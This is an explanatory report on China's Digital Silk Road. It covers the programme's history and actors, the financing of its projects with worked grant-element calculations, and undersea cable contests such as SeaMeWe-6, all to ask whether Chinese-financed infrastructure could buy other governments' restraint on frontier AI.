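# The Digital Silk Road and whether Chinese-financed data infrastructure could buy restraint on frontier AI

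## What the Digital Silk Road is, and the idea of trading infrastructure for AI restraint

The Digital Silk Road is the spread of Chinese digital infrastructure abroad with the support of the Chinese state. It includes undersea cables, mobile networks, data centres, cloud services and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). It began in 2015 as the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure building and investment, and it spans Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America.

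Governments in these regions want the infrastructure, which gives China something to bargain with. China might be able to supply cables and data centres on the condition that the recipient government agrees not to build the most powerful kinds of AI. There is no public record of Beijing proposing such an exchange. Whether anyone could arrange it depends on what the Digital Silk Road consists of, who in China controls it and what they want from it.

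### From the Belt and Road to the Digital Silk Road

Xi Jinping, China's president, proposed the Belt and Road Initiative on visits to Central Asia and Southeast Asia in September and October 2013. It had a land route, the Silk Road Economic Belt, and a sea route, the 21st-Century Maritime Silk Road. In March 2015, the National Development and Reform Commission, which is China's economic planning ministry, and the foreign and commerce ministries detailed the plan in a white paper, *Vision and Actions on Jointly Building Silk Road Economic Belt* (2015). It set five goals: coordinating policy, connecting infrastructure, easing trade, integrating finance and building ties between peoples.

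The digital part was only two sentences long and followed passages on roads, ports, aviation, pipelines and power grids. It called for cross-border optical cables, undersea cables between continents and better satellite links to create an "Information Silk Road", but named no project, sum or deadline.

The idea of a Digital Silk Road nevertheless grew quickly. Thibaut (2026) traces its rise in *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In 2017 China signed a declaration on the digital economy with Saudi Arabia, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and several others, and by 2019 it was promoting the Digital Silk Road as an initiative in its own right. The Chinese government already included AI, quantum computing, big data, cloud computing and smart cities in the Digital Silk Road in a progress report from that period,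 *The Belt and Road Initiative*.

The name then became a liability, as American officials pressed other governments not to buy Chinese network equipment, above all from Huawei, the world's largest maker of it. From 2019 China's central government mentioned the Digital Silk Road much less, but provincial governments carried on, issuing 42 documents on the subject in 2021 alone. According to Thibaut, the central government revived the Digital Silk Road in 2023, when Xi spoke of moving from "hard" to "soft" connectivity, which meant adding services, scientific exchange and AI governance to the cables.

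*Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, gives a different account of the later years. Chilukuri and Scanlon searched central policy documents up to September 2025 and found far fewer mentions of the Digital Silk Road than in the early years. They conclude that the label faded while the activity grew. Both accounts may be right, since Thibaut relies on speeches, forums and diplomatic initiatives, while Chilukuri and Scanlon rely on policy papers. Beijing still uses the name. According to Xinhua's *Digital Silk Road forum in China eyes intelligence-driven cooperation* (2026), about 800 people from more than 50 countries and regions attended a Digital Silk Road forum in Xi'an in July 2026, the third in three years. China's current five-year plan, from March 2026, also calls for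 wider Belt and Road cooperation on AI.

### Where it begins and ends

By June 2023 China had signed Belt and Road agreements with more than 150 countries, according to the government white paper *The Belt and Road Initiative*. Far fewer governments have signed agreements specifically about the Digital Silk Road. Chilukuri and Scanlon count 16, while China Daily's *Digital cooperation seen as key to world's recovery* gives the official figure as 17 by the end of 2022. These agreements are memoranda of understanding, which the Council on Foreign Relations notes are not legally binding. Chinese technology and telecommunications firms had projects or investments in at least 165 countries as of 2022, including close American allies such as the United Kingdom. A country can have a Huawei network without having signed either kind of agreement.

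Chilukuri and Scanlon add that no government has signed a Digital Silk Road memorandum since 2020, but the source they cite dates from February 2021, so it cannot support a claim about later years. Thibaut reports that in 2023 fourteen developing countries agreed to "build a Digital Silk Road" under a Beijing initiative on the digital economy. Chilukuri and Scanlon's claim may still be literally true, because this was a joint declaration and not a memorandum between two governments, but governments were still signing up in 2023.

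Many digital agreements go by other names. The *List of Practical Cooperation Deliverables of the Third Belt and Road Forum* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes new documents with Algeria, Tunisia, Iran and the Philippines on digital and information communications, and a memorandum with Turkmenistan on investment in the digital economy. None of these entries mentions the Digital Silk Road.

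A narrow definition, which includes only projects labelled "Digital Silk Road", is easy to apply but leaves out most of what Chinese firms build. Which projects it includes depends partly on marketing. Huawei once advertised its work on a cable between Finland and Germany as a "direct Digital Silk Road", and Chilukuri and Scanlon doubt that it would do so today. In Southeast Asia, the internet companies Tencent and Alibaba applied the label to investments that largely followed their existing commercial plans, because it brought them political support.

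Chilukuri and Scanlon define it more widely, as "the state-enabled diffusion of Chinese digital infrastructure and technologies in foreign markets". State help can then be a loan for a particular project, diplomatic backing, work on technical standards, training, or a subsidy at home that lets a company quote a lower price abroad. This definition covers the unlabelled projects, but it excludes very little, because most large Chinese technology firms have had some such help. It also includes business that began long before 2015. Huawei and ZTE, another equipment maker, have been expanding in Africa since the early 2000s.

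The wider definition has a more serious gap for a question about bargaining, because it does not distinguish projects that needed the state from projects that would have gone ahead anyway. Suppose Huawei sells equipment to a private phone company on commercial terms, and a Chinese state bank finances a national data centre. The definition counts both. Beijing could have made the data centre conditional on a promise simply by telling the bank to hold back the loan, but to do the same with the phone network, it would have had to order Huawei to turn down a customer.

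### Who does what

Beijing calls the arrangement "government guidance and enterprise leadership". The guidance comes from the State Council, China's cabinet, and from five ministries: the planning commission and the ministries for foreign affairs, commerce, industry and information technology, and science and technology. They mostly create openings for companies. In 2023 the industry ministry signed the telecommunications documents with Algeria and the others, and the commerce ministry signed memoranda on electronic commerce with the Philippines and Indonesia. Companies then pursue their own contracts within these frameworks.

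Two policy banks (state banks that lend for government purposes) supply credit where Beijing sees a strategic interest. The Export-Import Bank of China (China Exim) supports Chinese exports, often with concessional loans, which carry easier terms than the borrower could get on the market. The China Development Bank makes fewer but larger overseas loans. A state insurer, Sinosure, covers lenders against default. Most digital projects, however, receive no direct state loan.

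Companies build the infrastructure, and they differ widely in what they sell and who owns them. Huawei belongs to its employees and operates in more than 170 countries. State-owned shareholders hold a controlling stake in its competitor ZTE. HMN Tech is a private company that lays undersea cables. Alibaba is publicly traded and runs data centres and cloud services. The state owns "golden shares" in some of Alibaba's local units. These are small holdings, often of 1 percent, that carry special rights over important business decisions.

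Analysts disagree about how firmly Beijing steers the Digital Silk Road. Some see a strategy that China's leaders direct, and others a loose slogan that firms and provinces attach to whatever they were already doing. Chilukuri and Scanlon want Washington to counter the Digital Silk Road and have no obvious motive to play down Beijing's control, yet they conclude that the government controls firms' overseas business less than outsiders have often assumed. Thibaut adds that Chinese firms sometimes compete directly with one another in the same foreign markets. That makes the slogan view more plausible for ordinary commercial sales, though less so for the big projects that depend on state credit.

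It also affects what China could credibly offer. Beijing can promise a policy-bank loan or a minister's signature on its own authority. A promise that Alibaba will open a data centre in a particular country and run it for ten years is less credible, because the company would do so only if it expected to make money there or if the state pressured or compensated it.

### What Beijing says it wants, and what its critics see

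In the 2015 white paper, the National Development and Reform Commission and its partner ministries described the whole initiative as a way to raise growth by joining markets. They committed it to mutual benefit, market rules and non-interference in other countries' internal affairs. The language has changed little since. Speakers at the Xi'an forum in 2026 talked about partner countries sharing in the dividends of digital technology. Bangladesh's telecommunications minister, Faqir Mahbub Anam, called the Digital Silk Road "an economic lifeline", and Senegal's, Samba Diouf, pointed to memoranda with China from June 2025 on electronic commerce, cybersecurity and rural connectivity.

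The benefits are real, even though guests at a Chinese forum can be expected to speak well of them. The Cairo Review's *The Digital Silk Road and Africa's Connectivity Future* says that at least 38 African countries have worked with Chinese companies on fibre-optic networks, data centres or other advanced technology. Although the essay is otherwise wary of all outside suppliers, it concludes that African economies could not have built this infrastructure alone in any realistic time.

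Beijing's stated aims are political as well as economic. Carrozza (2025), in *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, examined a wide range of Chinese texts and found that official discourse presents the initiative as a means of advancing cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state should govern the internet within its own borders.

Chilukuri and Scanlon add an account of China's self-interest, listing five goals: to rely less on American-dominated networks, strengthen China's own digital economy, find buyers for surplus production, win foreign markets for Chinese firms, and gain closer ties with partner governments and leverage over them. Leverage here means the ability to change a government's behaviour by threatening to withhold something it needs. The evidence is strongest for the commercial goals. In 2015 overcapacity in China's fibre-optics industry exceeded 50 percent,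 and the State Council recommended expanding sales abroad. By 2024 Huawei was earning 41 percent of its revenue outside China.

The evidence for leverage is thinner. Chilukuri and Scanlon cite research showing that countries that receive Chinese infrastructure finance are often more closely aligned with China in foreign policy, but this could also be because China lends to governments that already agree with it. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that Beijing could use stolen data to blackmail politicians, and that Chinese equipment could help governments watch and censor their own citizens. The surveillance worry is better supported, because Chinese companies have already helped other governments build such systems, while blackmail is so far only a possibility. Some officials Chilukuri and Scanlon interviewed in emerging markets were not concerned even about spying: "We don't care about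 being listened to by the Chinese."

None of the five goals concerns how powerful an AI system a partner country may build. The commercial goals arguably work against restraint, because a firm that sells chips and data centres sells more when its customers' ambitions grow. A loan condition on another country's AI policy would also be hard to reconcile with China's professed policy of non-interference.

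### Frontier AI and restraint

Modern AI systems are built around models, which are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, a computer runs huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to summarise a hospital patient's file. Both need compute, the processing capacity that specialised chips provide. Training a leading model takes a very large cluster of chips working together for weeks or months. A single act of inference takes very little compute by comparison, but the total becomes large when millions of people use a model every day.

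Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary now. People who want limits on such models fear that the models could help attackers break into computer networks or make weapons, or could escape human control. They therefore want frontier models trained in fewer places. Restraint here means a government's commitment not to train frontier AI or host its training, or to do so only within agreed limits.

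A government could accept that commitment and still use a great deal of AI. Its tax office and hospitals need inference, which smaller data centres can supply. This makes a trade conceivable in which China, or another supplier, would provide the means to use AI and the recipient would give up training the most powerful models.

### A benefit with a condition, and dependence without one

An inducement is a benefit given on condition that the recipient does something or refrains from it. For example, China Exim could try to secure restraint on AI by offering a cheap loan for a national data centre, under a contract that obliges the borrowing government to host no frontier training. If the government broke its word, China Exim would stop paying out the loan.

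Without the clause, the government could still accept the same loan and data centre, move its tax records onto the Chinese cloud and hire engineers who have trained on Huawei's systems. Ten years later, changing suppliers would be slow and expensive. The country would depend on China but would have promised nothing about AI. It might never train a frontier model, but only because it lacked the money, the chips or the desire. If that changed, nothing in the contract would stop it from training one, perhaps with Chinese equipment.

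The second story is much closer to what observers describe. The Cairo Review notes that Chinese digital projects in Africa carry no explicit conditions about how a country governs itself, but still create long operational relationships that shape later choices. Thibaut describes the same effect in purchasing, where a government that has bought the network has a reason to buy the matching data centre and then the matching software.

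A supplier can later use a government's dependence as leverage by threatening to cut off service or support unless the government changes course. Unlike an offer, such a threat imposes a condition the government did not agree to when it took the infrastructure, and it gives the government good reason to look for another supplier. An offer buys restraint only if China would have withheld the infrastructure had the government refused the condition, and the government would have pursued frontier AI without the offer.

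## How the projects are financed

How easily Beijing could attach a condition to a project depends on who pays for it.

### A state project from agreement to repayment

Suppose a communications ministry wants a national network and data centre costing $100 million. Its government first signs a framework agreement with China that names the project and outlines how China will help pay for it. The ministry then signs a commercial contract with a Chinese company to build the network at a set price.

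In practice, the contractor often gets involved well before the governments have agreed on anything. For *Brokers on the Ground*, Wu followed 24 Chinese commercial loans in Ghana and Zambia and interviewed 79 people in those countries and in China. In rural Ghana, Chinese contractors helped draft proposals for electrification, prepared the paperwork for the lender and China's commerce ministry, and found a Chinese bank willing to lend. Ghanaian ministries then took the proposals through domestic approvals and won the support of senior politicians. These were power projects with commercial lenders, so a digital project with a China Exim loan may run differently, but Wu's warning would apply to both: the contractor wants the deal to close, and a government that leaves it to arrange the loan has less time to check the project and less bargaining power over the terms.

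The finance ministry next signs a loan agreement with China Exim. If the loan is concessional, it usually comes with a grace period of several years, when the borrower pays interest but no principal. The loan is also usually "tied", meaning the borrower must spend it on goods and services from Chinese firms. China Exim typically requires at least half of the goods to come from Chinese suppliers, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon. The China Development Bank once explained on its website that such loans help Chinese companies expand abroad by helping foreign customers buy their equipment.

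China Exim generally pays the contractor directly. As the work proceeds, the contractor submits invoices, the ministry confirms the work, and the bank transfers the money, often from one account in China to another. The borrowing government gets the network and must repay the loan, but it may never handle the money.

The treasury then repays the loan out of general revenue, whether or not the network earns anything. If the loan is in dollars, the treasury has to obtain dollars to repay it. Chinese lenders have also become more careful about getting their money back. AidData, a research lab at William & Mary in the United States, tracks individual Chinese loans. Its report *Belt and Road Reboot* (Parks, Malik and colleagues, 2023) found that 72 percent of China's lending to low- and middle-income countries was backed by collateral, up from 19 percent at the start of the century. The collateral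 is often cash in an account that the lender can draw on if the borrower falls behind.

China Exim lent Kenya about $200 million on concessional terms for a government cloud facility, a network and a public safety centre. It lent Ghana about the same amount through a buyer's credit, a loan to a foreign customer for buying Chinese exports. Ghana used the credit to buy 8,400 surveillance cameras, two data centres and software to analyse the footage.

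Beijing could write a promise about AI into either the framework agreement or the loan agreement, and some Chinese loan contracts already contain political clauses. China Exim could stop payment to enforce the promise, but only during construction. Once the network is finished and the contractor has received the last payment, China Exim has nothing left to withhold on that loan. Stopping payment earlier would also leave the Chinese contractor with unpaid bills and a half-built network.

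### Commercial loans, supplier credit and company investment

A loan from a state-owned commercial bank, such as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), can work in much the same way. The main difference is that the bank expects to make a profit, so it charges closer to the market rate and may ask Sinosure to insure the loan. Wu counts more than 30 Chinese commercial creditors that together lent $29.2 billion to African governments between 2000 and 2024. The state owns the largest of these banks, so Beijing could probably press them to add a condition, though that would mean asking them to turn down loans they considered good business.

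With supplier credit, the company that builds the project lets the customer pay over several years. The company carries the debt on its own books and may later find a bank to take it over. Sinohydro, a state-owned construction company, did this in Ghana and Zambia to win contracts. An equipment maker can sell a mobile network the same way, and the customer may be a private phone company with no government involvement.

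In a direct investment, a Chinese cloud company might build a data centre with its own money, keep ownership and rent out the capacity. The host government takes on no debt, but it does not own the building or the machines inside, and the company may close the site if too few customers come.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, estimated that only about 10 percent of Digital Silk Road projects received direct state-backed loans between 2015 and 2022. The policy banks' share of total spending is probably higher, because they tend to finance large projects that a single firm would struggle to pay for, such as undersea cables and satellite systems.

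The estimate also leaves out help that companies receive at home. Huawei reportedly got $75 billion in state support between 2008 and 2018, and such subsidies have sometimes let Huawei and ZTE bid at least 30 percent below Western competitors. Huawei has also received state loans for its foreign projects. Chinese banks lent $14.8 billion for 99 of these projects between 1997 and 2019, an average of about $150 million each, and the two policy banks made 81 of the loans.

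China Exim can lend to one government and refuse its neighbour, but a subsidy Huawei received years ago lowers its prices for every customer, including those that have made no commitments to China.

### Less lending to Africa, more to richer countries

Researchers disagree about whether Chinese lending has collapsed, largely because they count different lenders and borrowers.

The best-known figures for Africa come from the Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *Chinese Loans to Africa Database* (2022), which covers loans from Chinese policy banks, commercial banks, government bodies and companies to African governments, state-owned firms and regional institutions. It records what lenders commit to lend, not what they pay out or get back. *China's strategic realignment of financing in Africa* (Krieger, 2026), a note for the German development bank KfW, summarises the latest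 update. Lending peaked at $28.8 billion in 2016 and was down to $2.1 billion in 2024. Only five countries received loans in 2024, and Angola took almost 70 percent of the money.

Digital projects were a small part of this lending even when lending was high. The Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *Relative Risk and the Rate of Return* (2024) puts loans for information and communication technology at $15.67 billion out of $182.28 billion between 2000 and 2023, which is less than 9 percent, or about $650 million a year for the whole continent. Energy received four times as much. The database does not cover loans to private phone companies, so total Chinese credit for African networks must be larger, but African governments have little say over those loans.

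AidData's *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted $2.2 trillion in loans and grants worldwide from 1,193 Chinese state lenders and donors between 2000 and 2023. The total covers private borrowers as well as governments, in rich countries as well as poor ones. In 2023, China committed $141 billion, compared with the World Bank's $92 billion.

China's overseas lending has shifted toward richer countries and away from infrastructure. Upper-middle-income and high-income countries received 12 percent of the total in 2000 and 76 percent in 2023. Infrastructure's share of lending has fallen from 75 percent to less than 25 percent. The United States is the largest recipient, with more than $200 billion. *China's massive overseas lending portfolio shifts course* (Wooley 2025) reports that some of that money went into data centres in Northern Virginia and credit lines for companies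 such as Amazon and Tesla. Much of this is ordinary lending for profit, and it would be odd to read it as an attempt to influence American AI policy.

Estimates of Chinese lending vary widely by dataset. For 2021, AidData found $75.5 billion in new Chinese lending to low- and middle-income countries, while the World Bank's debt statistics show $7.1 billion and a worldwide database at Boston University shows $3.7 billion. The Boston database covers only the two policy banks and only debts that a government owes or guarantees, whereas AidData covers 180 lenders and many kinds of credit. AidData is the better measure of China's weight in world finance, but the Boston figure is more relevant to a communications minister seeking a cheap loan from China Exim.

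Meanwhile, the old loans are falling due. By 2023 the grace period had ended on 55 percent of Chinese loans to low- and middle-income countries, and AidData expects this to reach 75 percent by 2030. *Africa's Debt Repayment to China Now Exceeds New Loans* (Shinn 2026) reports a comparison of new lending and repayments by ONE Data, the research arm of an anti-poverty campaign. A decade ago, low- and lower-middle-income countries received $48 billion more from Chinese lenders than they paid back, but now they pay back $24 billion more than they receive. Africa went from receiving a net $30 billion to paying out a net $22 billion. Each of these sums almost certainly covers several years, since the Boston researchers found less than $30 billion in new African loans even in 2016.

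A government that is short of dollars may want to postpone an old debt more than it wants a new data centre, and China could in principle grant the delay in return for a promise of restraint on frontier AI.

### What the investment figures include

As state loans have shrunk, companies have put in more of their own money. In *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2026 H1*, Nedopil (2026) counted $126.4 billion in new Chinese deals in 150 Belt and Road countries in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half since 2013. Private companies accounted for 48 percent of the total, up from 13 percent in 2020.

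Nedopil's total of $126.3 billion counts construction contracts and Chinese investment, not loans. The contracts make up $76.5 billion, which Chinese builders expect to earn from customers who may pay with their own funds or borrow from someone else. In Egypt, for example, Chinese contractors are building battery storage with up to $223.5 million in loans from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The other $49.8 billion is investment, but it includes projects that companies have announced and may never finish. China's commerce ministry reported only $14.66 billion of direct investment in Belt and Road countries for January to May, though it does not say clearly which countries it counts.

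Nedopil puts $17 billion of the total under "technology", and about three-quarters of that is investment. The category includes large batteries for power grids and a green ammonia plant in Ethiopia as well as digital projects, so the figure doesn't measure the size of the Digital Silk Road. The deals Nedopil highlights in technology and manufacturing are a $2.6 billion battery factory in Indonesia and a $2.4 billion battery park in Portugal, neither of which involves cables, cloud services or AI. The published total doesn't show how much of the $17 billion is digital.

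Chilukuri and Scanlon use earlier figures from this series to argue that Digital Silk Road investment grew by 794 percent in 2022 and by another 905 percent in 2023. If the technology category was as broad then as it is now, much of that growth may have come from batteries and solar panels.

The average size of investments above $100 million reached a record $958 million in the first half of 2026. Nedopil concludes that the era of "small yet beautiful" projects, which Beijing has promoted for years, is over. Krieger, by contrast, sees China following the slogan in Africa, where it now rarely makes state loans for projects above $1 billion. Nedopil is probably describing corporate investment, and Krieger state lending. State lenders have become cautious about large loans to governments, while companies are building very large factories for themselves.

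### Who took over from the policy banks

Chilukuri and Scanlon accept that the policy banks have cut their lending sharply, but argue that Chinese commercial banks "covered their retreat". They cite the People's Bank of China, whose share of overseas lending rose from 6 percent in 2013 to 54 percent in 2021.

The figures, from *Belt and Road Reboot*, do not support the argument. The People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, was mostly making emergency loans to governments that were running out of foreign currency. Parks and colleagues found that such rescue lending grew from 5 percent of China's loans to low- and middle-income countries in 2013 to 58 percent in 2021. A finance ministry can use a rescue loan to repay old debts or rebuild its reserves, but the loan does not provide a data centre.

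The policy banks' average share of lending halved, from 60 percent in 2014–2017 to 30 percent in 2018–2021, while the real commercial banks' share rose only from 18 to 22 percent. Over the same years, lending for infrastructure fell from 65 to 31 percent of the total. Chilukuri and Scanlon also say that policy-bank lending fell by 86 percent between 2016 and 2024, but they cite the same study, whose lending data stop in 2021. Policy-bank lending did fall, but that study cannot show how far it had fallen by 2024.

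Chilukuri and Scanlon may still be right that the policy banks will regain some of their earlier role. After the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, Xi told both banks to set up new financing windows. Chilukuri and Scanlon value these at nearly $100 billion in total and expect some of the money to go to digital infrastructure. The windows had not revived lending to African governments by the end of 2024, but one year is a short time to plan and sign large projects.

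### How much of a loan is a gift

A government that borrows $100 million has to pay it back, so the loan is worth much less to it than $100 million. The government gains the difference between China's terms and the terms it could get elsewhere. The usual measure is the grant element, the share of a loan that amounts to a gift.

The calculation works because a payment due later is less of a burden than one due now. A government that can borrow at 5 percent would need to set aside only about 61 cents today to pay a dollar in ten years. The 5 percent is the discount rate, and the 61 cents is the dollar's present value. The gift is the amount of the loan minus the total present value of the repayments.

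If China Exim lent the $100 million for the network at 2 percent interest, with five years' grace followed by 15 equal annual repayments of principal, the treasury would pay $2 million a year in interest for the first five years. From the sixth year it would also repay about $6.7 million of principal annually, and the interest would fall as the debt shrank. Its payments over 20 years would total $126 million. At a 5 percent discount rate, those payments have a present value of about $73 million, so the grant element is about 27 percent. At 9 percent, their present value is $49 million and the grant element is 51 percent.

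A government that would otherwise have to borrow at 9 percent gains almost twice as much from the same Chinese loan as one that could borrow at 5 percent.

Official statistics use fixed rates instead. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose rules AidData applies to Chinese loans, sets the discount rate at 9 percent for low-income countries, 7 percent for lower-middle-income countries and 6 percent for upper-middle-income countries. To count as aid, a loan to a government needs a grant element of at least 45, 15 or 10 percent respectively. The example would qualify in all three groups. Fixed rates allow comparisons between lenders, but they can be far from the rate a particular government would have to pay.

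The price of the network also matters, because the loan is tied and the ministry is not free to choose the cheapest supplier in the world. If the Chinese contractor charges 20 percent more than the winner of an open competition would have, the ministry pays $100 million for a network worth about $83 million, and about $17 million of the gift goes back to the contractor.

| Discount rate | Present value of repayments | Gift in the loan | Gift after a 20 percent overcharge |
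|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $72.5 million | $27.5 million | $10.8 million |
| 7 percent | $59.5 million | $40.5 million | $23.8 million |
| 9 percent | $49.4 million | $50.6 million | $33.9 million |

At a 5 percent discount rate, an overcharge of about 38 percent would cancel out the loan's subsidy, leaving the government no better off than if it had borrowed on the market and held an open tender.

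The 20 percent is an assumption, and the true figure could be higher or lower. A prominent Kenyan lawyer has alleged that Chinese firms routinely offer kickbacks worth 10 to 30 percent of a contract, which they would presumably try to recover through the price. But Huawei and ZTE have often been the cheapest bidders by a wide margin, so a government that buys from them with a tied loan may not be overpaying. If it could have got the same price without the loan, though, the low price is not a benefit of China Exim's financing.

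### Why the net gift measures the inducement

If China Exim demanded restraint on AI and the government refused, the government could borrow at 5 percent, hold an open competition and build the network anyway. It would be about $11 million worse off than if it had taken the loan. That is the most it should be willing to give up for the loan, so the inducement is worth about $11 million, or about a ninth of the $100 million headline figure.

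This reasoning assumes that the government can borrow elsewhere. Some governments cannot borrow on the market at a reasonable rate, and for them China's offer may be the only way to get the network in the next ten years. The offer is then worth the value of the network minus the repayments. Speed has value too. Parks and colleagues found in 2023 that infrastructure projects with Chinese finance take about three years to complete. World Bank projects under the bank's strictest safeguards take more than seven years to go from proposal to start, and another six to finish. A president who faces an election in four years might accept quite poor terms to get the network sooner.

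Lending $100 million on the terms above costs China about $14 million, measured against the return on its currency reserves. The State Administration of Foreign Exchange, which manages the reserves and owned about 89 percent of China Exim in 2017, said they earned an average of 3.35 percent a year between 2008 and 2017. The $14 million is less than the extra $17 million that the contractor collects, so if the borrower repays in full, China as a whole could gain slightly from a loan that the borrower also finds attractive. But repayment is far from certain. AidData estimated in 2023 that 80 percent of China's lending in the developing world was to countries in financial distress.

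Cheap loans of this kind have also become rare. In *Chasing China*, Parks and colleagues calculate that the average grant element of China's overseas lending fell from 7.4 percent in 2000 to 1.4 percent in 2023. At that average, a $100 million loan contains the equivalent of a $1.4 million gift. The average includes a lot of commercial lending to rich countries, and a poor country borrowing from China Exim would normally get better terms. But Chinese loans and grants that qualified as aid totaled only $1.9 billion in 2023, across all purposes and countries. Beijing would have to be much more generous than it has recently been to make a serious offer to even a few governments with real ambitions in AI.

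## Undersea cables and mobile networks

To get its people online, a country needs undersea cables to the rest of the world and mobile networks at home. Chinese companies supply much of the world's mobile equipment but only a small part of its undersea cable, so Beijing has less bargaining power over cables than over mobile networks.

### How a cable project works

An undersea cable contains thin glass fibres that carry data as pulses of light. These cables handle about 99 percent of internet traffic between continents. Chilukuri and Scanlon count 650 active and planned cables, up from 299 in 2015.

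A single company can own an undersea cable, but a long one may cost $500 million or more, so phone and internet companies often form a consortium to share the cost. The owners start the project, choose the route and the supplier, and divide the capacity among themselves to use or sell. They therefore control who can use the cable and how much those users pay. American technology companies now own or lease almost half of the world's undersea capacity.

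The supplier makes the cable and the amplifiers that keep the signal strong, lays the cable from a ship and hands it over. According to a Reuters story carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, an American official said that HMN Tech could hide surveillance equipment inside a cable, but offered no evidence. Chilukuri and Scanlon want to keep HMN Tech out of important projects, but they rate the risk of tampering with the cable itself as low, because operators would probably notice a breach quickly and most of the data is encrypted.

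Landing stations, the buildings near the shore where undersea cables join national networks, are considered easier targets for spies. Whoever runs a station can copy traffic, cut it off, or charge other companies to connect. Encryption makes copied traffic hard to read but doesn't prevent a shutdown.

A cable also needs the host government's permission to come ashore, and the government can refuse or demand changes. The permit often involves several offices. In June 2026, a regional coastal commission in Chile approved the landing of Google's Humboldt cable to Australia, as Puranoticia reported in *Aprueban en Valparaíso proyecto de cable submarino que conectará Chile con Asia-Pacífico* (2026).

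Anchors, fishing gear and earthquakes regularly damage cables. To repair one, a ship finds the break, lifts both ends and splices in a new length. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay or repair cables, according to an industry committee cited in Reuters' *中美在海底的一场无声较量*. A country with one or two cables can therefore lose most of its connection while it waits for a ship. The ship may also need a permit to work, and Chilukuri and Scanlon warn that China could delay repairs in waters it claims.

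### HMN Tech's share of the market

Four companies dominate the undersea cable business: SubCom of the United States, NEC of Japan, Alcatel Submarine Networks of France and HMN Tech, which was called Huawei Marine Networks until Huawei sold it. Chilukuri and Scanlon report that HMN Tech built nearly one in five new cables between 2020 and 2024, but only 7 percent of all undersea cable worldwide. American and allied companies built more than 90 percent.

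These figures are compatible because HMN Tech dates only from 2008, when its competitors had already laid a great deal of cable, and because a count of new cables gives a short link between two islands the same weight as a cable across an ocean. The research firm TeleGeography expects HMN Tech's share to shrink to about 5 percent, probably because of American and allied efforts to block it.

A government that wants a cable can usually find a supplier outside China. HMN Tech's main attraction is its price. Beijing would have more to offer where a Chinese company also owns or pays for the cable.

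### PEACE, SAIL and SeaMeWe-6

The PEACE cable, short for Pakistan and East Africa Connecting Europe, runs from Pakistan through the Red Sea and Egypt to France, with a branch to Kenya. Hengtong, a private Chinese cable maker, owns the cable through a subsidiary and also controls HMN Tech, which built it. The project is a commercial investment that Hengtong recoups by selling capacity to phone companies. As with Huawei's commercial sales, Beijing could not easily have made the project conditional on a promise about AI.

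The South Atlantic Inter Link (SAIL) connects Brazil and Cameroon. Its owners are China Unicom, one of China's three big state-owned phone companies, and Camtel, Cameroon's state phone company. China Unicom worked on the cable with Huawei Marine in 2018, according to Diálogo's *Digital Silk Road*. A political condition would have been easier to arrange here because both owners are state companies. Diálogo, a magazine of the US military's Southern Command, warns that Chinese involvement in such cables could allow interception or disruption, but it gives no example of either on SAIL.

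SeaMeWe-6 is the best-documented case of a government using money and threats to change a decision about a cable. It will run 19,200 kilometres from Singapore to France, according to SubCom (2022), with branches to South Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Most public information about the contest to build it comes from a Reuters investigation that relied heavily on unnamed people involved in the deal.

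The owners were a consortium of more than a dozen companies, including Microsoft, the French phone company Orange and all three Chinese state carriers. In early 2020 they chose HMN Tech, whose $500 million bid was about a third lower than SubCom's, according to The London Weekly. That implies SubCom bid around $750 million.

Washington then lobbied the cable's owners. The State Department worked through its embassies and warned other countries about HMN Tech. The US Trade and Development Agency gave $3.8 million in training grants to five phone companies along the route, Asia Times reports. One executive was shown a spreadsheet indicating that the cable would be worthless if HMN Tech built it. When the consortium reopened the bidding in February 2021, SubCom bid about $600 million, backed by loans from the US Export-Import Bank, and HMN Tech cut its price to $475 million. According to Light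 Reading's *US hardball drove Chinese vendor from huge cable project*, several members argued that SubCom was the better deal once they allowed for the risk of American sanctions.

The consortium chose SubCom in February 2022. Two of the Chinese carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, gave up their planned stake of 20 percent between them, because Beijing would not approve their participation with SubCom as the builder. China Unicom stayed, and Submarine Cable Map's *SeaMeWe-6* still lists it among the owners. The cable should enter service in 2027.

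The consortium accepted a price $125 million higher than HMN Tech's. The training grants covered only a small part of the difference. The loans may have helped, but the threat of sanctions probably mattered more. Washington could also easily check whether the consortium kept its promise, because everyone can see which company is laying a cable.

American pressure has affected other projects too. IEEE ComSoc's *Geopolitical tensions arise in Asia over subsea fiber optic cable projects* cites a Reuters count of at least six private cable deals in the Asia-Pacific over four years in which the US government either kept HMN Tech from winning the contract or forced companies to reroute or abandon cables between American and Chinese territory. A World Bank-led project for three Pacific island nations ended without a contract after similar warnings, according to the South China Morning Post's *World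 Bank-backed Pacific undersea cable project ditched*.

SubCom, the American supplier, also has government ties. Marine Technology News' *Inside the Subsea Cable Firm Secretly Helping America Take on China*, another Reuters investigation, describes the company's deepening relationship with the Pentagon. Governments concerned about spying may therefore have reason to worry about either supplier.

### The dispute over the Chile–China cable

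The most prominent dispute in 2026 has been over the Chile–China Express, a proposed cable of nearly 20,000 kilometres between Hong Kong and the Chilean coast near Valparaíso. China Mobile would own the cable, which would cost about $500 million.

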